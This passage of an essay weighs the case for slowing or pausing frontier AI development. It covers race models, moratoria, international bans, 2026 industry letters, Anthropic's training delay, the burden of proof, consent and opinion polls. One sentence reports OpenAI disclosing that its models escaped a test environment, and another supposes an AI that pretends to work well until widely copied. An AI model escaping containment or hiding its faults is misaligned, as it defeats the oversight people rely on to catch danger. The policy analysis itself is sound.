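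The 40 per cent figure depends on the errors being independent. If all ten developers relied on a single test that was wrong 5 per cent of the time, they would all err together, and the chance of a launch would be only 5 per cent. Real laboratories share many methods, so the actual chance is probably between these two figures.

The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a decision. If ten governments all had to approve a safe system, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that at least one refused would be 40 per cent. A majority of the ten would be wrong only about three times in a million. People designing an international regulator should therefore be wary of giving every member a veto.

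### How rivalry erodes caution

The developers discussed so far have all wanted the same thing. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, examines what happens when each also wants to win. In its model, each team has a level of capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

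Suppose there are two teams and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, by slightly more than Δ. Doing so is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore cut corners unless

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

This is also the most care the leader can take and still win. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is complete, the leader chooses *s* = 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the risk falls to 40 per cent. If enmity is 0.3 or below, the leader can take every precaution without losing.

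The most surprising result in "Racing to the Precipice" is that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. In one example, two completely hostile teams are each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 2. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both take full precautions and the risk of catastrophe is zero, because cutting corners would improve the chance of winning too little to be worth the danger. If each knows only its own capability, the average risk is 33 per cent. If each also knows its rival's, the risk is 42 per cent, since a leader who sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. Adding teams also raises the risk, which is 60 per cent for five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability.

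The model is a severe simplification. It assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their own systems are, can always make them completely safe by slowing down, and can't make agreements. The last assumption matters most for policy. Without an agreement, a company that publishes how close it is to finishing may frighten its rivals into hurrying. But companies that have made an agreement need some information about one another to know that nobody is cheating. It would make sense for outside inspectors to report whether a company is keeping its safety commitments without revealing how far ahead it is.

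Developers could become less cautious without wanting a disaster. According to *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), they would invest less in safety research, be less willing to wait while engineers installed and tested controls, and avoid controls that made a system slower or used a lot of computing power.

### When the leader waits

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares three ways to bring about a delay. The simplest is for the leading developer to use some of its lead to take precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no regulator, is unlikely to become permanent, and ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

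A delay could let a more careless competitor launch first. Suppose the leader's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if launched now and a 6 per cent chance after the wait, while the nearest rival's would have a 30 per cent chance. Waiting lowers the total risk only if the chance that the rival launches first is below one in six, so a leader who is unsure of the size of its lead may reasonably hesitate to wait. Legg and Nesov earlier debated this same issue of being first.

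A leading developer can also pause too early. If the pause achieves nothing, people may be less willing to pause later, when it would help more.

Advocates reply that the competitor may also agree to stop if the case for more precautions is very clear. They add that careful companies may change their rivals' behaviour before any emergency arises, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Critics point out that Anthropic has to build frontier models to have this influence. Amodei accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

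The larger problem is that a leading developer has little time to pause before competitors catch up. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Bostrom's model favours a 1.3-year pause when the risk starts at 50 per cent, and no company has a lead that long. A leader acting alone could therefore complete the first and most productive part of the pause, but probably not the rest.

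### A government moratorium

A government can stop every company in its territory at once, so none of them falls behind a domestic rival. But Bostrom warns that officials may write rules that produce paperwork and "safety theater" while the real dangers remain. If the rules exempt national security, AI development may move to the military, where fewer outsiders can see it, destructive uses get more emphasis, and a small group could use AI to seize power.

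A temporary ban might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. This can happen even without weakness of will. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they always have time to wait another few decades, and by then their successors will be in the same position. He thinks a ban that officials introduce for practical reasons is less likely to become permanent than one that comes from a popular movement against AI. A law could also set an expiry date for the ban, though legislators could renew the law.

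In principle, governments could avoid a ban by allowing development whenever a company meets a safety standard. But there is no settled method for writing that standard or deciding whether a model meets it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts that officials would have to make disputed judgements, but he prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

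*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes a limit that does not depend on judging how dangerous a model is. Companies would report how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would check the reports, and the government would cap the share used to make models more capable. In the paper's example, a company's share for this research falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while its share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. The company would therefore keep earning money from its models, which removes one of the main commercial objections to a pause. However, a company's researchers could still evade the cap by describing capability work as safety work.

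The most common objection to any national slowdown is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't draw on American companies' work. They learn from the answers of American models, copy proven methods, and buy similar training material later, when it is cheaper. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy.

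If American companies halved their speed and Chinese companies kept theirs, an American lead of six and a half months would last 13 months. If the Chinese companies also slowed, to three quarters of their present speed, it would last 26. These speeds are hypothetical, and a Chinese laboratory that caught up might start making discoveries of its own. Still, it is probably too pessimistic to assume, as many do, that China would keep advancing at full speed while America stood still. American companies that delay only the public release of their models may not lose any ground, since they can keep improving them internally while giving competitors less to study.

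### An international prohibition

Countries that distrust one another could all agree to prohibit every new frontier system. Bostrom thinks that if they could verify the ban, they might avoid the shift to military projects that a national moratorium could cause. But a worldwide ban would leave nowhere for development to continue, so it would be the most likely of the three to become permanent, and the body that enforced it could grow into a global tyranny. Without strict enforcement, work would continue in secret programmes and in the countries least willing to cooperate. Even an honest signatory might provoke a conflict by accusing another of cheating.

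Verifying compliance is the hardest part of maintaining a delay. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground, where they couldn't. Later treaties capped missiles, which satellites can count, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

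Advocates can reply that inspectors don't need to tell these two apart if the data centre is supposed to be switched off. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both sides might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest centres were idle. This would be expensive, because the same computers serve paying customers, but tolerable for a few months. It would also be much less likely to become permanent than a general ban.

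Whether rivals would want such a deal depends partly on what they believe. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two countries race. In one case, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to overtake it. The second case ends if the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if it merely has fewer chips. On this model, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing could do more to bring about an agreement than export controls, although Amodei wants both. Talk of a decisive victory does harm because the more each side expects to gain by winning, the fewer agreements it will think worth keeping.

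Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. Amodei says little about international agreement in his November essay and apparently expects a domestic slowdown to achieve much more. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, and someone who shares Lifland's view of its difficulty has little reason to be satisfied with a national policy.

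### Letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

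Bostrom warns that people who call for a pause lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows. The 2023 letter is a fair test of this, and the damage to credibility seems to have been limited. Amodei still says that a pause "made little sense back then", but he and several other company heads now endorse a slower pace.

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. But the statement didn't explain who would decide when scientists agreed or how anyone would enforce the ban, and the heads of the leading laboratories did not sign.

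In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter was published in July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the proposal.

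The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development without saying that anyone should do so yet, which made it easier for people with different views to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry feel trapped by competition, but it gives much less reason to think they would accept any particular limit.

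When the company heads called for a slower pace in September, the political response was poor. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) recounts President Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. By the end of the month, Trump and six AI companies had signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Such an accord might help people discover errors, but it doesn't stop a company that wants to go faster.

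### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run from November to January is the clearest case so far of a leading company delaying by choice. Amodei explains, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The company is using the time productively, and these changes may outlast the delay.

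Outsiders can't check the dates. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, and that the company alone decides when its work is good enough. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, before its shares went on sale. A false statement to them could bring legal penalties, so the delay is probably genuine. It seems to have cost Anthropic little, since the company kept releasing products. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, though index funds had to buy them that day.

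Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay substantial in a race this close. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is so much shorter than the delay because Anthropic has delayed only one training run. Its staff can still improve algorithms, run smaller experiments and use existing models to help, which will make the later run more productive.

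Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. These waits add up, because each one delays the next generation of models and everything built with its help. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

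| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months to fully automated AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
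| 15 per cent cap on computing power for capability research | About a year to the intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

These estimates come from closely related models, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The uncertainty around the medians is also wide, and Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Still, by these estimates, none of Amodei's own measures would come close to providing the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

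In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day promise almost laughable. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he ought to stop the car. The complaint is fair if the promise is Anthropic's main answer to the danger. But Amodei calls the promise an experiment and a first small step, and Lifland sees some value in practising the technique.

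A very short delay also needs only a small reduction in risk to justify it. If the postponement holds up superintelligence by three days, about 510,000 people will die in that time, or 0.006 per cent of humanity. On the person-affecting view, the delay is worthwhile if six weeks of security and alignment work lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.006 percentage points, which they quite plausibly do. The two-to-three-day estimate is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic was right to wait, but it is a strong reason not to count the delay as a slowdown of the field.

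It is also weak evidence of what a company would do under real pressure, since Anthropic had recently raised $81 billion and could resume whenever it chose. A harder test would be a delay, perhaps an indefinite one, that let a rival overtake it. There is some evidence that Anthropic will accept this kind of loss. Amodei says it gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. But those were decisions by one unusually safety-minded company, and the unilateralist's curse concerns the least cautious developer.

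### Limits that governments could enforce

As of early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to an enforced slowdown because it would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

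Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. It has not passed either, and *Reason* magazine objected that it would criminalise AI that people already use. David Sacks dismissed Amodei's much milder plan for legislation as "regulatory capture", in which big companies use rules to protect themselves from competition. The accusation has some merit, because a large company can afford audits and waiting periods more easily than a small one. It is weaker against rules that apply only to the few companies at the frontier, and Amodei's plan would also leave them liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

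thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of that plan but doubts that its audits would have teeth. A company can write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little, and laboratories that promised evaluators the same access as employees have been reluctant to grant all of it, because they have trade secrets to protect. If even willing companies hesitate to open their doors, inspectors will probably need legal powers to enter the unwilling ones.

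On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. A parliamentary committee had asked for a dedicated AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Principles are easier to agree on than limits, but a country could sign up to human control in good faith and still let its companies develop AI as fast as they liked.

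No government has yet enforced a limit on the pace of frontier AI, so the main objections to such a limit are still predictions. Nobody knows whether companies would move abroad, whether auditors could tell safety research from capability research, or whether China would respond to American restraint by slowing down or speeding up. Audited reports of computer use could settle the question about auditors before any cap took effect, and would be useful even if the cap never did. The other questions may take much longer to answer, since most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin even if it passed.

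## The burden of proof and the consent of those at risk

Developers will probably have to decide whether to launch a system before anyone settles how dangerous that would be. Suppose an outside evaluator puts the risk of extinction from a new superintelligence at 5 per cent, the developer's staff put it at 0.1 per cent, and there is no test that both sides accept. If neither side can prove its figure, the decision may depend on which side bears the burden of proof.

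### Precautionary and proactionary principles

The precautionary principle is a family of rules, common in environmental law, for acting on a possible harm before scientists have established it. Governments adopted a weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. The Wingspread Declaration contains a stronger form, which applies to any threat to health or the environment, doesn't require the measures to be cost-effective, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

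In *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), Max More put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. He would restrict a technology only if the possible harm was both fairly likely and severe, and he would keep the restrictions proportionate. He complained that users of the precautionary principle imagined the worst about new technology and assumed that restrictions would do no harm. He thought that if people had always followed that principle, they would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. A revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), counts the costs of restrictions and lost opportunities "as fully as direct effects".

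Under the Rio wording, the company can't dismiss the evaluator's 5 per cent just because nobody has proved it, but somebody still has to work out whether a delay is cost-effective. Suppose six months of work would remove a fifth of the risk. That would save 80 million lives in expectation if the evaluator is right, and 1.6 million if the staff are right. Someone who thinks the two equally credible should expect to save about 41 million. About 31 million people would die during the six months, so the delay is worthwhile even if an immediate launch would have saved them all. If the staff are twice as credible as the evaluator, the expected saving falls to 28 million and the delay is no longer worthwhile on the person-affecting view.

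Under the Wingspread wording, the company has to show that its system is safe. There is no settled method for showing this, so the launch might have to wait for decades. Yoshua Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that even a 1 per cent chance of something going really badly was unacceptable to him, and this position would probably have a similar effect. More's complaint is fair here, because delay also threatens people's health. Supporters of delay could not prove that it is harmless either, so the strong principle, applied evenly, forbids both launching and delaying.

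Under More's principle, the evaluator has to make the case against a launch, and without an accepted test the launch would probably go ahead. More also gives proven dangers precedence over hypothetical ones, which favours today's patients over the possible victims of an AI that doesn't exist yet. But other parts of his principle favour caution, because he gives irreversible harm priority over temporary harm and gives less weight to harm that people can adapt to, and people can't adapt to extinction. His preference for compensation and legal liability over prohibition works for a chemical that makes some people ill, but after an extinction there would be nobody to sue or compensate.

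*Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) describes a more basic disagreement between people who would act and fix problems along the way and people who would resolve them before acting. As Ord pointed out, the first approach fails when a catastrophe leaves no chance to try again.

There are two good reasons to put most of the burden of proof on the company. First, the company holds the training records and the unreleased test results, and it would have a reason not to look for dangers if others had to prove them. Second, a needless delay is easier to correct than a fatal launch, though not for the people who die during the delay. But the standard has to be one that a safe system could meet. A rule that no evidence could satisfy is a permanent ban, and its supporters should defend it as one. A company might instead have to persuade independent evaluators that the risk is below an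 agreed level, for instance, rather than prove that it is zero.

### The Humanity+ panel

More and Yudkowsky argued the matter with each other on 9 January 2026, in an online panel held by the transhumanist organisation Humanity+. The other speakers were Anders Sandberg and the futurist Natasha Vita-More, who organised the panel. Vita-More (2025) had invited people to hear "four longtime friends with different views" in *AI and Human Change*. Her Human+ AI Project gives the date and links to the recording, and Mindplex reported that an edited video appeared on YouTube later that month.

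Not building AGI is dangerous, More argued, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AGI might help. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the recording, he also warned that stopping AI worldwide would take a "global authoritarian regime", which would threaten human freedom. Yudkowsky's proposal shows why someone might worry about enforcement. He described a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb data centres in a country that defied the ban, and he would count the outcome as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

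Enforcing a halt takes less control while the most capable systems depend on enormous data centres. But Sandberg pointed out that AI is becoming smaller and more efficient, unlike nuclear weapons, which still require large enrichment plants. If people could one day build a superintelligence on a home computer, enforcing a ban might mean monitoring every home. More's warning is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause of a year or two. By his own standard, the authoritarian regime is also a hypothetical danger, and he would have to give a reason to rank it above extinction.

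Sandberg took a position between the two. He favoured the "Swiss cheese" approach, in which several imperfect safeguards cover gaps in one another, but conceded that the combined safeguards would eventually fail. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who built a superintelligence by methods as opaque as today's would kill everyone, so adding safeguards would not help.

Vita-More wanted people to compromise with AIs instead of forcing them to obey. She observed that the four speakers were all good people who had known each other for decades, and that "we're not aligned". This is a nice point, but it leaves out power, because friends can safely disagree when none of them can permanently overrule all the others.

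Yudkowsky thought the speakers differed in their factual predictions, not their values. If so, better evidence could in principle resolve their disagreement, but it hasn't after nearly thirty years of argument.

### Technology's good record

People who would put the burden of proof on supporters of delay often appeal to history. Scott Alexander's *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes one such argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson argued that activists who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt certain they were saving the world, but by making it slow and expensive to build, they forced people to burn more fossil fuel and helped cause the present climate crisis.

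Alexander agreed about nuclear power, and thought that excessive review of medical research and new housing had done similar harm. The record is a good reason to distrust confident demands to stop a new technology, but it includes technologies that were restricted. One reader replied that nuclear power is safe today partly because governments regulated it heavily and the industry grew slowly.

Alexander first answered that a faulty reactor does limited damage, whereas a faulty AI might pretend to work well until there were millions of copies. He admitted that opponents of every technology have some story about why it is a special case, so he turned to the mathematics of betting.

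The Kelly rule sets how much to stake on a favourable bet that a gambler can repeat. If the bet is double or nothing and the chance of winning is *p*, the gambler should stake a fraction

*f* = 2*p* − 1

of their money each time. In Alexander's example, a slightly psychic gambler has $1,000 and guesses coin flips correctly 75 per cent of the time, so the right stake is half. Four bets would typically bring three wins and a loss, which turn $1,000 into about $1,690 in whatever order they come. A gambler who staked everything would be ruined by the one loss. Over ten bets, staking everything gives a much higher average, about $57,700 compared with $9,300. But that average comes entirely from a 6 per cent chance of finishing with $1,024,000, and the other 94 per cent of the time the gambler finishes with nothing.

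Alexander thinks that science and technology are excellent bets. Society survived leaded petrol and thalidomide, and the gains from other inventions far exceeded the losses. A technology that could destroy the world is different because it stakes everything. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, there would be some accidents and great abundance. If they tried ten like AI at the same odds, humanity's chance of surviving would be one in 1,024. Even at a 5 per cent risk each time, humanity would probably be extinct after 14 such technologies.

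Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected, among other things, that the Kelly rule is right only for someone whose benefit from money grows with its logarithm. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the rule taken literally forbids any risk of total loss. It would have forbidden the first vaccination, which Alexander says had some minute chance of creating a pathogen that killed everybody. He doesn't apply the rule that strictly, and he thinks a world that never tried to build AI would be "pretty depressing". The Kelly rule therefore can't settle whether a 5 per cent risk is too high, but it does show that a good average result is not enough to justify a bet that could lose everything.

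Another reader thought the rule favoured AI research, because people can divide the research into many small projects and expand it as long as those go well. This is right while each failure is survivable, and it is a reason to proceed in steps and stop when one goes badly. Someone else argued that refusing to build AI also stakes everything. A permanent refusal might, if humanity needs AI to survive some other danger. A delay is closer to sitting out a few rounds, although about 0.8 per cent of humanity dies in each year of delay.

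The comparison doesn't hold for a person with a year to live, who will soon lose the whole stake anyway. A bet at very bad odds may be in their interest. Alexander argues for protecting humanity as a whole, and the dying could reasonably object that the burden of that protection falls on them.

### Who has agreed to what

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families and countrymen in severe danger for a possible cure. Nobody has asked the families and countrymen either. This is a strong objection to any company that says it is launching on behalf of patients, because patients can't accept the risk for everyone else.

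A supporter of faster development can answer that the people who die during a delay didn't consent to it. If a government prohibits the launch of an AI that would have cured them, it has made a decision about their lives without asking them, and they can't reverse that decision later.

Both complaints are correct, so requiring everyone's consent can't determine whether the company should launch or delay. One refusal among 8 billion people would stop a launch forever if everyone had a veto, and the company would have to launch at once if each patient could veto a delay. Children can't give informed consent to either a launch or a delay.

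The complaint against a failed launch is stronger, however, because such a launch kills people who were in no danger from the disease it was meant to cure, while a delay leaves patients with an illness they already had. This favours delay, but less so if a government imposes it by force, as in Barnett's comparison with the gunman and the surgeon.

Unanimous consent is unrealistic, but people can have a public decision by someone they can hold to account. Neither a company's board nor the US Congress has that kind of authority over people in Kenya, who cannot hold either to account. The lack of consent is therefore a better argument for taking the decision away from companies than for any particular launch date, since an informed public might vote to hurry.

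### Old and young, rich and poor

People would have different interests in such a vote. Suppose that an immediate launch carries the evaluator's 5 per cent risk and that ten years of work would lower it to 1 per cent. The table shows each person's chance of living to see a successful launch.

| Chance of living another ten years without it | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 98% (a healthy young adult) | 95% | 97% |
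| 30% (someone very old or seriously ill) | 95% | 30% |
| 92% (the average for everyone alive) | 95% | 91% |

Waiting benefits anyone whose chance of living another ten years is above 96 per cent. That is probably most people, since about half the world is in its early thirties or younger. But waiting lowers the average chance of survival, because the old and sick lose much more than the young gain. If everyone voted for their own survival, the majority would choose to wait, even though more people would die as a result.

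The example also shows why Bostrom thinks that priority for the worst-off favours an earlier launch. The old or sick person loses as much as 32 healthy young people gain. If that person's interests count double, it would take 65 young people to balance the loss. People with poor lives also have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger, so their youth does not give them more reason to wait. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest nations, and the difference in age only partly offsets this.

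It isn't obvious who the worst-off are, because an 80-year-old has fewer years left than a 20-year-old but has already had 60 more. Bostrom thinks the years a person has already had shouldn't count against them. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, with only one dose available. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just for having lived less.

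Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over to argue against the view that a life is full at about 70. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive. It also casts some doubt on the idea that the sick have little to lose, since these patients were very reluctant to give up even a few weeks of life in exchange for better health. They might be just as reluctant to risk all the life they have left. The argument about the poor has a weak point too, because it assumes the benefits will reach them. If rich countries get the treatments decades earlier, the poor will have taken the same risk of extinction for much less benefit.

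### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center found nearly the same share in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Verasight asked about an actual pause (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*).

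| Source | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, 30 July–4 August 2025 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place? | 67% in favour, 16% opposed, 17% not sure |

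Verasight described the pause as something "some experts have proposed" and mentioned no disadvantages, which probably raised support. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such measures, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. That position is close to the strong precautionary principle, although respondents may not have meant "proven" as strictly as a regulator would.

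Support for a complete stop is less clear. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that a large majority of US voters back a bill that would also ban superintelligence, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligence. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Experts seem less keen than the public to slow down. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October survey of 103 AI researchers, in which nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems.

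In the AP-NORC poll, 70 per cent of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60 per cent of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). This fits Bostrom's account of these groups' interests, but there are other explanations. Gallup (2026) found that young adults had become more sceptical of AI in several respects, including its overall impact.

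A Russian poll of 1,800 adults in November found the opposite pattern. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of people under 30 thought fears of AI getting out of human control were justified rather than exaggerated, compared with 68 per cent of those over 60. The questions differ, so the two polls don't contradict each other, but they give little reason to think people judge AI by how many years they have left.

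People who think AI is moving too fast may not be thinking about extinction. A truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. The questions in the table also didn't mention cures that a delay might postpone. The AI Policy Institute (2026) used a better method in June, when it asked 1,007 likely voters about AI regulation and paired most options with the strongest objection to each. A pollster could do the same for delay by telling people how many might die during a year's wait and how much safer experts think the wait would make the launch. It would also help to poll people outside the United States, who make up about 96 per cent of those at risk.
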